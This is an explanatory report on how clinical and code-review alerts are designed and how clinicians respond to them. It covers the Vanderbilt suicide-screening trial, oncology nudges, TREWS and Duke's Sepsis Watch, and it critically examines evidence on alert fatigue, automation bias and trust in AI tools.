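This was a before-and-after comparison with a small first batch, and the bugs probably differed between the two. The nightly run covered all the existing code, including problems the company had lived with for some time. During code review, Infer normally reports only problems that the new change introduces, which are easier to fix and more clearly the developer's responsibility. Some of the rise from nearly zero to 70% may therefore come from differences in the bugs, though that is partly what "relevance" meant here.

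A separate list of alerts can work when it is somebody's job to read it. One way Facebook's security engineers use another tool, Zoncolan, is to search and sort its reports in a separate interface and pass the important ones to product teams. Distefano and colleagues put Zoncolan's "action rate" above 80%, although that figure seems to include reports made during code review.

A warning that reaches an ordinary developer late competes with many other tasks. According to Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021), warnings raised after a code change is merged usually join a backlog. One engineer's backlog can easily hold hundreds of items, so an important warning may get lost among trivial ones.

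### Interruptive or passive display

A passive display lets the clinician carry on without responding, so it is less annoying than an interruptive alert but much easier to miss.

*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in a randomised trial at three neurology clinics of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Some neurological conditions raise the risk of suicide, but not all of these clinics screened every patient for it. When a patient checked in, a model used their health record to estimate the chance of a suicide attempt within 30 days. Over six months, the model estimated a risk of 2% or more at 596 of 7,732 visits (8%).

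The records system randomly assigned each of those 596 visits to one of the two displays. In the interruptive version, a pop-up prompted the clinician to assess the patient's suicide risk, and an icon appeared in the panel that summarises the patient's record. The passive version had only the icon, with the words "elevated suicide risk score". Clinicians who hovered over the icon saw the same pop-up and could respond in the same way.

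| | Interruptive | Passive |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician decided to screen | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Clinician documented a risk assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

The pop-up did far better on both measures. Clinicians responded to it by choosing to screen in 42% of visits, but only about half of those decisions led to an assessment recorded in the patient's notes. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *AI tested for alerting clinicians of suicide risk at three VUMC clinics* (2025) presents the 42% as completed assessments, for which 22% is the safer figure. Walsh and colleagues also describe the decision rate as 18 times higher with the pop-up, but 18 is the odds ratio, and the rate was about 11 times higher.

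The trial had no group without an alert, so the closest comparison is with the previous year, when clinicians in the same clinics documented an assessment in 8% of visits by patients with similar predicted risk. Compared with that year, the pop-up nearly tripled the rate, while the icon did not raise it. This comparison is rough because the researchers found the earlier assessments by searching notes for key phrases.

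The trial was also too small to show whether either alert prevented suicide attempts, and the researchers found no record of suicidal thoughts or attempts in either group in the following 30 days. But the average predicted risk was about 3.3%, so if the scores were accurate, about 19 of the 561 patients would have attempted suicide in that time. Either the model greatly overestimated the risk for these patients, or Vanderbilt's records missed some attempts, perhaps because the patients went elsewhere for treatment.

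The response may well be weaker elsewhere. The study took place at one medical centre, the clinicians knew about it, and the researchers were testing their own system. In Roshanov and colleagues' analysis, the odds of a positive result were about four times as high when a system's developers ran the trial. The 71 clinicians also saw the pop-up only 289 times in six months, or about four times each, so they had little chance to grow tired of it.

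A review of medication alerts seems at first to contradict the Vanderbilt result. *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) examined 39 articles, 22 of which measured whether prescribers changed the prescription. Prescribers accepted 39% of the advice that came in pop-ups and 62% of the advice that came in other ways.

However, only seven of those 22 studies tested an alternative to pop-ups, and none of the alternatives resembled Vanderbilt's icon. Four studies sent the alert to a pharmacist, two used fax or post, and in one the prescribers started the check themselves. The comparison is mostly between a computer and a pharmacist, who can discard irrelevant alerts before troubling a doctor, so a hospital can't use it to decide whether to replace its pop-ups with icons.

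Hussain and colleagues also found that acceptance rates depend heavily on how researchers count. Three studies reported rates of 18%, 26% and 40% when they counted only clicks inside the pop-up, and 47%, 41% and 66% when they also counted later changes to the prescription. Counting only clicks misses doctors who act later, as many probably did in Samal and colleagues' study, but counting later changes includes some that doctors would have made without the alert. The acceptance rates of two alert designs are comparable only if researchers counted them in the same way.

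### Inside or outside the usual software

Studies disagree on whether alerts work better inside the health record. The argument for putting them there is that clinicians already use the record and can see the alert without opening anything else. Kawamoto and colleagues found that the success rate of systems integrated with charting or ordering software was 37 percentage points higher than that of stand-alone systems. Roshanov and colleagues found the opposite in a larger set of trials, where advice inside the record had 0.37 times the odds of success. At that odds ratio, if a stand-alone system had a 70% chance of success, an integrated one would have a 46% chance.

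Roshanov and colleagues suggest that a prompt becomes less effective when it appears among many others. That could explain the reversal, since Kawamoto and colleagues' trials end in 2003 and health records have gained many more alerts since then. Integration may be convenient for the clinician but still a poor choice for an alert that shares a window with many others.

A cancer programme at the University of Pennsylvania moved its prompts out of the patient record. Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, wanted oncologists to have more "serious illness conversations", which are structured around a patient's prognosis, goals and wishes for treatment. Oncologists often put these off, partly because they correctly identify fewer than half of the patients who will die within six to twelve months.

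A model estimated each patient's risk of dying within 180 days, and 78 clinicians received three behavioural nudges, small changes in how a choice appears that leave people free to decide:

- A weekly email told them how many of these conversations they had held and how they compared with their colleagues.
- The email linked to a list of up to six patients due the following week who had the highest predicted risk, provided it was at least 10%.
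- On the morning of each listed patient's appointment, a text message reminded them to consider the conversation, unless they had opted out.

The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which every clinic eventually gets the intervention but the start dates are assigned at random. Clinicians held the conversation in 3.6% of visits by high-risk patients before the intervention and in 15.2% afterwards, an adjusted difference of 11.6 percentage points. The rate also rose by nearly two percentage points among patients the model had not flagged, perhaps because clinicians had got used to thinking about prognosis.

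Manz and colleagues could not separate the effects of the nudges, but they suspect that the automatic text message mattered most. For about a year, including the control period, clinicians had already been getting weekly emails that compared them with their colleagues, and the rate had stayed below 4%. The intervention mainly added the names of particular patients and a reminder on the day, which supports their suspicion.

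*Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) followed the clinics for 40 weeks and found that the effect lasted, with conversations rising from 3.4% to 13.5% of high-risk visits. The odds of a conversation rose about 4.5-fold in the raw figures but 2.6-fold after adjustment for the clinic and the period, so the nudges probably explain only part of the increase. More than 85% of these visits still had no recorded conversation. The model did identify the right group, since 35% of the high-risk patients died by the end of follow-up, compared with 3% of the others.

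Among patients who died, the share who received chemotherapy or similar drugs in their last two weeks fell from 10.4% to 7.5%. Manz and colleagues found no difference in hospice use, intensive care or deaths in hospital.

A later trial found a much smaller benefit. *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer* tested nudges to clinicians, to patients and to both in a trial of 4,450 patients. Compared with an active control group, which also received some intervention, the combination brought only a marginal improvement in documented conversations.

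### Recommending an action and making it easy

A clinician who sees only a risk score must work out what to do about it. An alert can also recommend an action, such as prescribing a particular drug for a patient at high risk of heart disease. Kawamoto and colleagues found that systems that recommended an action had a success rate 35 percentage points higher than those that only assessed the patient. Making the recommendation more specific, wording it more strongly or citing research in support of it made little difference.

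An alert can also let the clinician carry out its recommendation directly. In Kwan and colleagues' analysis, systems with this feature had gains 4.4 points larger than those without it, but Hussain and colleagues found no clear benefit from shortcuts in medication alerts. How the shortcut works may matter. Orders from Samal and colleagues' kidney-disease alert still needed a signature, and most were never signed.

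A default order goes further, because the recommended action happens unless the clinician stops it. *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 562 patients with advanced cancer whom an algorithm had identified from their health records. The system ordered a consultation with palliative care specialists, who treat symptoms and help patients plan their care. Clinicians had to give a reason to opt out. In the default group, 44% of patients had a consultation, compared with 8% under usual care.

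This is a much larger gain than the text messages achieved, but the texts asked busy oncologists to hold a difficult conversation themselves, while the default order handed the patient to another team. The trial also combined the default with the required justification, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The value of a default also depends on how well the patients are chosen. An unnecessary palliative care consultation takes some time and may alarm the patient, but an unnecessary drug order could do real harm.

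### Requiring a reason for declining

Asking clinicians for a reason when they dismiss an alert makes dismissal slightly harder, gives them a moment to reconsider and leaves a record for later review. This feature has the most consistent support of all those discussed here. Kawamoto and colleagues found a success rate 41 percentage points higher in systems that asked for a reason. Roshanov and colleagues found about 11 times the odds of success, although the margin of error ran from 2 to 64. Kwan and colleagues put the extra gain at 4.8 percentage points, with a margin of error that almost reached zero. These analyses probably share many trials, so they are not independent confirmations. Hussain and colleagues again found no clear benefit for medication alerts.

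The reasons prescribers record aren't always true. In a study that Hussain and colleagues cite, researchers found evidence of monitoring in only 36% of the cases where prescribers gave "will monitor" as their reason.

Making an alert even harder to decline can also be dangerous. Roshanov and colleagues describe a trial of an alert about prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, together with a common antibiotic. Prescribers could get past it only by confirming that the patient had a particular kind of pneumonia or by contacting a pharmacist. They dropped the order after 57% of alerts, compared with 13% in a control group that received the same warning by phone from pharmacists. The researchers stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment that four patients needed, a harm that the high response rate did not reveal.

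### The cost of interrupting

An alert that interrupts people is more likely to get a response, but it also adds to their total alert load. Suppose, as an invented example, that clinicians respond to 40% of pop-ups when a visit has only one, and that extra reminders cause the 30% falls in acceptance that Ancker and colleagues found. Each extra pop-up would then cut the response rate for all of them by 30%, so a second pop-up would lower it from 40% to 28%.

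| Pop-ups per visit | Response to each | Total responses per 100 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40 |
| 2 | 28% | 56 |
| 3 | 20% | 59 |
| 4 | 14% | 55 |
| 5 | 10% | 48 |

Adding the fourth pop-up reduces the total because people respond less to the other three alerts, which probably belong to other teams. The team that added it would see a 14% response, compared with perhaps 4% for an icon, so a trial that measured only that alert would count as a success. An icon that drew a 4% response and distracted nobody would have brought the total to about 63.

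Few researchers have looked for this kind of loss. Only 17 of the 122 trials in Kwan and colleagues' analysis accounted for alert fatigue in the system's design or delivery. Walsh, who led the suicide-screening trial, said in Vanderbilt University Medical Center's statement that health systems have to weigh the effectiveness of interruptive alerts against their downsides.

One way to limit interruptions is to show alerts only for patients whose risk scores are high enough. The trial's preprint, *Randomized Controlled Comparative Effectiveness Trial of Risk Model-Guided Clinical Decision Support*, estimates that prompting clinicians to screen every patient would have meant about 60 prompts a day across the clinics. Using the model cut that to four to six, about half of them pop-ups. A hospital could run several alerts at that rate, but not if each appeared at every visit.

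## How people decide whether to believe an alert

Clinicians usually know something about a patient before an alert arrives. They may have examined the patient, read the notes or heard from a nurse, and they have to weigh the alert against what they already know. Even an accurate alert is useless to them if it repeats what they already suspect, arrives after treatment has started or gives them nothing to check.

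### Weighing an alert against other evidence

Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine an alert with earlier evidence. It uses odds, so a 20% chance of sepsis, for instance, becomes odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25.

odds after the alert = odds before the alert × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the system's sensitivity divided by its false-positive rate. In test results that the US medical device regulator, FDA (2026), published, one commercial sepsis system flagged 79.4% of hospital visits with sepsis and 10.5% of those without. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 7.6. Three doctors who get the same alert from this system should end up with very different beliefs:

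| What the doctor knows | Chance of sepsis before the alert | Chance after the alert |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's heart is racing, but they have just been for a walk | 0.5% | 4% |
| Nothing in particular | 3% | 19% |
| The patient has a fever, low blood pressure and a likely infection | 50% | 88% |

The 3% is roughly the sepsis rate in the FDA test, and the other two starting points are invented. The final figures in those two rows are probably too high, because the formula assumes that the alert is based on evidence the doctor hasn't counted yet. If the fever and low blood pressure triggered the alert, the third doctor has already counted them and should barely change their mind. If the racing heart triggered it, the first doctor already has an explanation other than sepsis.

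The alert also has to change a decision. At 50%, the third doctor would probably order antibiotics without the alert. The second doctor had no particular suspicion and now has a good reason to check on the patient, even though the alert is probably false.

Clinicians describe much the same reasoning. *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition* (2022) reports interviews with 15 nurses, physicians and other prescribers at the University of Pennsylvania. One prescriber routinely dismissed sepsis pop-ups about patients they had followed for days, because the pop-ups only listed vital signs and suggested no next step. Interviewees thought alerts would be most useful to people with less experience or information, such as surgeons who seldom treat sepsis or night-shift doctors who may not see the patient. The interviewees all had under ten years of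 hospital experience, so senior doctors might see even less use for alerts.

### How clinicians responded to TREWS

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) is a sepsis model from Johns Hopkins University. Its developers recorded in unusual detail what clinicians did with its alerts. When a patient's risk score crosses the threshold, an icon appears in the clinician's patient list. The clinician can open a page showing the data behind the alert, then record whether they think the patient has sepsis, but they are not required to respond.

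Between April 2018 and March 2020, TREWS screened 469,419 patient visits at five hospitals and raised alerts about 31,591 of them. The developers counted an alert as adopted if a clinician entered an evaluation in the tool, whether that evaluation confirmed sepsis or dismissed the alert. By that definition, adoption was 89%. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) also reports this figure. Clinicians evaluated 73% of alerts within three hours and 53% within one.

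The 89% figure measures attention and is weak evidence of belief. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in only 38% of the alerts they evaluated, and a study of drug alerts would probably have counted the other 62% as overrides. Comparing the 89% with the high override rates of other systems is therefore misleading.

The clinicians' judgements were accurate to some extent. They confirmed 71% of the alerts they evaluated about patients who met the criteria for sepsis that the researchers later applied to the records. The published totals imply that they confirmed about 25% of the rest. However, the criteria relied partly on clinicians' orders, so a doctor who believed an alert and ordered antibiotics made the patient more likely to count as a sepsis case.

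The 89% evaluation rate for TREWS alerts is high for an icon, since the suicide-risk icon at Vanderbilt led to screening in only 4% of visits. Hospital doctors already look for sepsis, and federal quality measures track how they treat it, whereas suicide screening was not routine in all of the neurology clinics. Nurses could also review a TREWS alert first and pass it to a doctor. Recording an opinion about sepsis also takes less effort than questioning a patient about suicide.

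The researchers then looked at what predicted a prompt evaluation and what predicted a wrong dismissal. The analysis of prompt evaluation included 3,775 sepsis patients who had no antibiotic order when the alert appeared and received antibiotics within a day. The analysis of wrong dismissal included 2,463 sepsis patients whose alert a clinician had evaluated promptly and who went on to have a substantial course of antibiotics, usually four days or more. Clinicians had dismissed 712 of those 2,463 alerts (29%).

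| | Evaluation within three hours | Dismissal of an alert about a real case |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | More likely if over 70 | More likely if younger, acutely very ill or without key symptoms of sepsis |
| Clinician | More likely in the emergency department, or after recent use of the tool | Less likely in both of these groups |
| Time and workload | More likely from 7am to 3pm; less likely if the unit had had many alerts in the past day | More likely from 3pm to 7am |

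How promptly clinicians evaluated an alert depended most on their own situation. Emergency department staff were 22% more likely than others to evaluate an alert in time, and so were recent users of the tool. Practice may build trust, or recent users may have liked the tool from the start. The researchers suggest that busy staff dismissed alerts in the evening and at night because this was quicker than evaluating them and completing the documentation.

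Clinicians were more likely to reject a correct sepsis alert when the patient lacked the usual signs. This is the most worrying result, because a doctor is least likely to have already suspected sepsis in these patients, so an alert could add the most.

### What clinicians said about TREWS

Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed 13 physicians and 7 nurses at one of the five hospitals, a community hospital with 285 beds. All 20 preferred TREWS to the hospital's previous sepsis alert, which followed fixed rules. One physician called the old alert "irritating" because it kept prompting doctors to repeat a blood test, even after they had ruled out sepsis.

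The interviewees described TREWS as a second pair of eyes. An alert could make them consider sepsis, but they insisted on making the diagnosis themselves, and they wanted to check the alert against the patient. After early feedback from clinicians, the developers made the system wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before sending an alert, so that clinicians would have something to check. Henry and colleagues think this probably helped clinicians to trust it.

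Waiting uses up the time that a sepsis alert is meant to gain. Bayesian Health (2026), which now sells the system, advertises that the system finds patients who "don't yet look sick". The interviews and the dismissal data both suggest that clinicians will find alerts about these patients the hardest to believe. When asked what would persuade them to act before symptoms appeared, clinicians mentioned evidence from trials, or having dismissed an alert and later learned that the patient had sepsis.

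The 20 interviewees worked at one hospital, had used TREWS for at least six months, and had agreed to talk to a team that included its developers. Colleagues who had stopped using the tool might have given different answers.

### Prompt confirmation and survival

Adams and colleagues' (2022) outcome study of TREWS covered 764,707 patient visits, 17,538 of them with sepsis. It compared sepsis patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with those whose alert clinicians dismissed, ignored or confirmed later. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that the first group's in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower, or about 18% lower in relative terms.

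Suchi Saria, the senior author of all three TREWS studies, founded and runs Bayesian Health and owns part of it. Johns Hopkins also holds equity, and a licence agreement entitles the university, Saria and the lead author of the adoption study to a share of revenue. The commercial stakes have grown since 2022. The FDA cleared the product in April 2026, and in September Bayesian Health announced that Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, had approved an add-on payment for it.

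Even if the authors had no stake, the comparison could not by itself show that the alerts saved lives, because clinicians chose which alerts to confirm. They presumably found it easier to confirm an alert about a patient with obvious sepsis, whom they would have treated quickly anyway. Patients with a confusing illness were more likely to be in the comparison group, and they may be more likely to die whether or not anyone confirms the alert. An overstretched ward could skew the comparison in a similar way if its staff are slow both to answer alerts and to treat patients.

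An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose an alert does nothing. Of 200 sepsis patients, 100 have obvious cases with a 10% risk of death, and 100 have confusing cases with a 20% risk. Clinicians promptly confirm 80 of the obvious cases and 40 of the confusing ones.

| | Promptly confirmed | Not promptly confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious cases | 80 patients, 8 deaths | 20 patients, 2 deaths |
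| Confusing cases | 40 patients, 8 deaths | 60 patients, 12 deaths |
| All | 120 patients, 16 deaths (13.3%) | 80 patients, 14 deaths (17.5%) |

The useless alert appears to cut deaths by 4.2 percentage points, a bigger benefit than the one in the TREWS study.

The researchers address this by comparing similar cases. In the example, the false benefit disappears if we compare only cases that are equally obvious. Adams and colleagues left out patients who were already receiving antibiotics when the alert appeared, and adjusted for how patients presented and how ill they were. The adoption study made a similar comparison for the speed of treatment, adjusting for age, long-term illness, a standard score of acute severity, symptoms, other possible diagnoses, the time of day, the unit's workload and the clinician's experience with the tool. After those adjustments, the first antibiotic order still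 came 1.85 hours sooner when a clinician had promptly confirmed the alert.

These adjustments are sensible, but they can only use what is in the record. If a doctor acted quickly because a patient looked grey and frightened, and nobody wrote that down, the analysis will attribute the quick response to the alert. An emergency physician described the same limit in the alert system itself, telling Henry and colleagues that it "can't help you with what it can't see". The antibiotic result is also weakened by its comparison group, which includes patients whose doctors had decided they didn't have sepsis. We would expect those patients to wait longer for antibiotics.

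Some reports do not make this distinction. HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026) states that the tool has "reduced deaths by nearly 20%", and attributes this claim to Johns Hopkins. The 2022 study cannot support the claim, but a randomised trial could, because it would assign patients to groups by chance.

### Ignoring good advice and following bad advice

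People can misjudge an alert by rejecting good advice, which researchers call under-reliance or algorithm aversion, or by accepting bad advice, which is known as automation bias.

Five experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), whom Henry and colleagues cite, demonstrated the first error. Participants chose whether to stake their pay on forecasts from an algorithm or from a person. Those who had seen the algorithm make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the human forecaster. These were ordinary forecasting tasks with no patients involved, so the dismissal of 29% of real sepsis cases by TREWS users is more relevant to hospitals, though that figure doesn't come from an experiment.

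*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment on automation bias by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a breast scan looks. They believed that a new AI product was suggesting a category for each scan, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

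| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The fall is so large partly because it is measured from accuracy with correct advice. Radiologists with no advice might have scored below 80%, in which case the wrong suggestions reduced accuracy by less than the difference in the table. A system that is wrong in 12 of 40 cases would also be unusually bad, and real users might notice.

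A smaller experiment, reported in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, does have a baseline without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (weak bulges in an artery) in 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. The AI sometimes marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of those cases as normal when they worked alone, but only 23% after seeing the false finding. Very experienced readers rated 63% as normal both times. Each group made only 30 readings per condition, so this is weak evidence that experience fully protects readers, and the mammography result suggests that it doesn't.

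Warning people that a system is unreliable may not help much. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians in a chest X-ray study followed wrong advice even when they knew the system was unreliable. AI can also change people's confidence without making them look again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists sometimes changed only their confidence in a rating after seeing the AI's output. Their main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

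Automation bias weakens the usual case for keeping a person in charge, which is that the human and the AI will catch each other's mistakes. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, notes that recent studies cast doubt on whether they do.

An organisation that only urges its staff to trust alerts will lead them to reject fewer good alerts but accept more bad ones. A better goal is to widen the gap between the acceptance rates for good and bad alerts. With TREWS, people accepted 71% of good alerts and 25% of bad ones. If a training campaign raised both figures by 20 points, the overall acceptance rate would look much better, but staff would be no better at telling good alerts from bad ones.

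### What explanations do

An explanation could make people less likely to dismiss real alerts or act on false ones if it gives them something to check. A doctor who had missed a patient's falling blood pressure might take an alert more seriously if it listed the fall as a cause. A nurse who sees that a fast heart rate triggered the alert, and knows that the patient has just been out walking, can safely dismiss it.

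TREWS lists the measurements that went into each score and stars the most important ones. In *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts*, Smith quotes Kathleen Blake, an adviser to the American Medical Association, who credits these explanations for the tool's high adoption. The clinicians gave them less credit. None of the 20 fully understood the model, some wrongly thought it checked fixed limits as the old alert had, and they did not expect a better understanding to change their decisions. They also had little time to explore features such as the stars. Nobody tested TREWS with and without the explanations, so neither view has direct support.

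Explanations may also make automation bias worse, because a wrong answer is more persuasive when it comes with reasons. RT Medical, a radiology website, briefly describes a study of AI based on language models in which explanations helped readers who could criticise them and harmed those who couldn't. This secondhand account of one study deserves little weight. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises a similar concern, that generative AI's fluent wording can convey more confidence than its answers deserve, but found no study that tested this directly.

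People need time to question even a good explanation. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) reports observations of radiologists in three departments of a large US hospital who used AI tools to look for lung cancer, look for breast cancer or estimate the age of children's bones. In all three departments, the AI often disagreed with the radiologist's first judgement and gave no reasons, which left the radiologists less certain than before.

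Only the lung cancer radiologists regularly used the AI's results to improve their own judgements. They had developed what Lebovitz and colleagues call "AI interrogation practices", ways of relating the AI's finding to what they already knew to resolve disagreements. This took a lot of effort from overworked staff. Radiologists in the other two departments either ignored the AI or accepted its results without much thought, so the lack of any way to question it seems to have led to both errors.

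The departments differed in their tools and tasks as well as their habits, so the study cannot show that the lung cancer team's practices would have worked elsewhere. It does suggest that a hospital should set aside time for clinicians to work through disagreements with the AI, because clinicians who have only a few seconds for each result can accept or reject it but can hardly question it.

*Critical Engagement* (2025) argues that medical AI should let practitioners understand how it reached a recommendation, so that they can decide whether to revise their own view and improve their practice over time. In RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar complains that radiology is "stuck between distrust and dependence". He and the physician Eric Topol instead want AI and radiologists to have clearly separate roles. People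 would then have fewer AI results to second-guess, but someone would still have to decide which cases the AI can safely handle alone.

### Building warranted trust

Trust in a tool is warranted when it matches how often the tool is right about the user's own patients. A short run of correct results is poor evidence of that accuracy. The mammography experiment used ten correct suggestions to make the system credible, but a tool that is wrong one time in ten would still get its first ten cases right about 35% of the time. Many TREWS users mentioned a department head's endorsement as a reason to use the tool, but an endorsement is no better as evidence unless the department head has looked at the results.

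Local validation is more informative. One physician interviewed by Henry and colleagues would want to know whether the patients in the validation study resembled their own, and interviewees at the University of Pennsylvania said that studies from their own hospital would influence them. Before TREWS went live at each hospital, its developers used that hospital's past data to set a threshold that would catch 80% of sepsis cases. They then ran the alerts in the background and checked how many there were.

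The commercial version of TREWS shows why users need local figures. Bayesian Health advertises that physicians confirmed one in three TREWS cases. In the FDA test, at four hospitals, 11.7% of individual flags appeared within 24 hours of the onset of sepsis. The two figures measure different things, because a patient can have several flags and the test counted a flag at the wrong time as false. But a nurse who expects one alert in three to be right may stop believing any of them after finding that it is closer to one in nine. The system also missed the test's sensitivity target, which required the whole margin of error to be above 80%. The FDA cleared it on the overall evidence, including its performance per flag.

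Users also need to learn how past alerts turned out. A doctor who dismisses an alert at the end of a shift may never hear that the patient developed sepsis overnight, and some TREWS users thought that learning of such a case would change their minds. Feedback should also cover false alarms that people believed, because hearing only about real cases they dismissed will push them towards accepting every alert. Alerts that clinicians acted on are harder to judge. If a patient gets antibiotics and recovers, the alert may have been right, or the patient may never have had sepsis.

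Finally, users need someone to contact when the tool seems wrong. TREWS had a feedback button for questions about its behaviour, and members of the deployment team attended staff meetings and met users individually. Clinicians told Henry and colleagues that this improved on earlier systems because they could ask why the developers had made certain choices and get things changed. This kind of feedback led to the rule that delayed alerts until there was a sign of organ dysfunction.

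## Who receives alerts in hospitals and who may act

Hospitals have to decide who receives an alert and what that person may do about it, because staff who believe an alert may still be unable to act on it. For example, a doctor may be busy with another patient when it arrives, or a nurse may have no authority to order treatment. The simplest choice is to alert whoever is treating the patient. Hospitals can instead send alerts to a dedicated nurse or team, who check them, contact the treating clinician and make sure the treatment happens.

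### Direct and routed alerts

A direct alert goes to the patient's own doctor or nurse, who checks the patient and then acts or asks someone else to act. TREWS works this way, and so does COMPOSER, a sepsis model that alerts nurses in two San Diego emergency departments and is described in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024). The recipient knows the patient and is close by, but also has other patients, and often nobody else notices if they dismiss the alert.

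A routed alert goes first to someone whose job includes handling alerts. That person reads the patient's record, phones the treating clinician and later checks what happened. Routing spares busy clinicians from pop-ups and makes someone responsible for follow-up, but it adds a handoff, and the person who first receives the alert usually cannot see the patient.

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina used pop-ups in its earlier warning system, and they appeared more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) reports that staff cancelled 86% of the pop-ups. When Duke built a new sepsis system, it sent the alerts to a nurse instead.

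### Sepsis Watch

Duke started using the new system, Sepsis Watch, in its emergency department in November 2018. A model estimates every hour how likely each patient is to develop sepsis within the next four hours. Separate rules check every five minutes whether the patient already meets the hospital's criteria for sepsis. A tablet app shows each patient as a coloured card: black for those who meet the criteria, red for high risk, orange for medium risk and yellow for low risk.

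Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020), in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, describe what happens next:

1. A nurse from the hospital's rapid response team checks the tablet for black and red cards.
2. The nurse phones the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patient in the emergency department.
3. The physician decides whether the patient needs treatment for sepsis. The nurse may not diagnose or treat it.
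4. If the physician agrees, the nurse moves the patient to a treatment list, which tracks the tests and drugs due within three and six hours. The nurse also leaves a note in the patient's record for the doctor who takes over on the ward.
5. The nurse keeps watching the list and phones again if a step is missing.

Duke's clinicians thought that most failures in sepsis care came from poor follow-up rather than missed detection. The hospital's figures fit this view. In the six months to August 2018, 90% of patients who developed sepsis in the emergency department had blood cultures within three hours, but only 62% had antibiotics in that time. Only 51% had both and a test for lactate, a sign of poor blood flow.

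The team set the threshold so that one nurse would get at most four high-risk alerts an hour. In practice, less than one call an hour was needed, since about 14 patients a day met the sepsis criteria and another 7 were at high risk. Red cards had a positive predictive value of 20%, so most calls about them concerned patients who would not develop sepsis.

At first the nurses had to call the doctor about every black or red card, so they didn't filter the alerts, but the doctor could talk to someone who knew the patient's record. Duke later stopped requiring calls about patients whose doctors had clearly ruled out sepsis or already started treatment.

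### What the doctors and nurses said

Sandhu and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed seven emergency physicians and eight rapid response nurses a few months after the system's launch. The physicians said that phone calls got their attention at once and tired them less than pop-ups, which they were more likely to ignore. They still found the calls disruptive, especially when they already knew what the nurse told them. One complained that ordering blood cultures reliably led to a call an hour later, which added little because the doctor had ordered them for a possible infection.

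Some calls came late because nurses waited for more information to appear in the record before they felt confident enough to phone. A doctor who was resuscitating a patient might also be out of reach for an hour or two. The model predicts only four hours ahead, so a two-hour delay could use up half of the warning time.

The nurses could raise a concern but had little power to press it. One said they didn't argue with a physician who wasn't worried about sepsis, because the physician knew the patient and the nurse was looking at a computer screen. Another thought that urging a doctor to start antibiotics "wouldn't go down too well" when the two had never worked together. Nurses also reported that some physicians feared a malpractice suit if they declined to treat a flagged patient who then developed sepsis.

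Four of the 15 interviewees had helped to develop Sepsis Watch, and all 15 had volunteered to take part, so other staff may have liked it less. The nurses, who had training, data on the programme's results and an interesting new role, were also more positive than the physicians, who mainly received phone calls.

### The work of making the calls

Much of what made the calls acceptable was not in the original design. *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins's study of Sepsis Watch, calls this "repair work", meaning mending the working relationships that a new technology disrupts. The study found that the rapid response nurses did most of it, and that such work often goes unseen and undervalued.

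The largest disruption was to the hierarchy between doctors and nurses. Nurses had to phone senior doctors, often strangers in another part of the hospital, about patients the nurses had never met. Hao's *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked* quotes one nurse's reaction, "Are you kidding me?" Head nurses held pizza parties to win their colleagues over.

The nurses worked out for themselves how to make the calls. They avoided shift changes, grouped patients from the same part of the department into one call and asked whether it was a good time to talk. They also started reading each patient's full record before phoning so that they could answer the doctor's questions, which the designers had not planned. But they could not explain why the model had flagged a patient. Dina Sarro, one of the nurses, says in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* that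 she had no good answer "because it's based on an algorithm".

Holding one alert back to combine it with others delays it, and HealthExec's *Duke U thinks health AI through* reports that the emotional effort these tactics required harmed the nurses' well-being.

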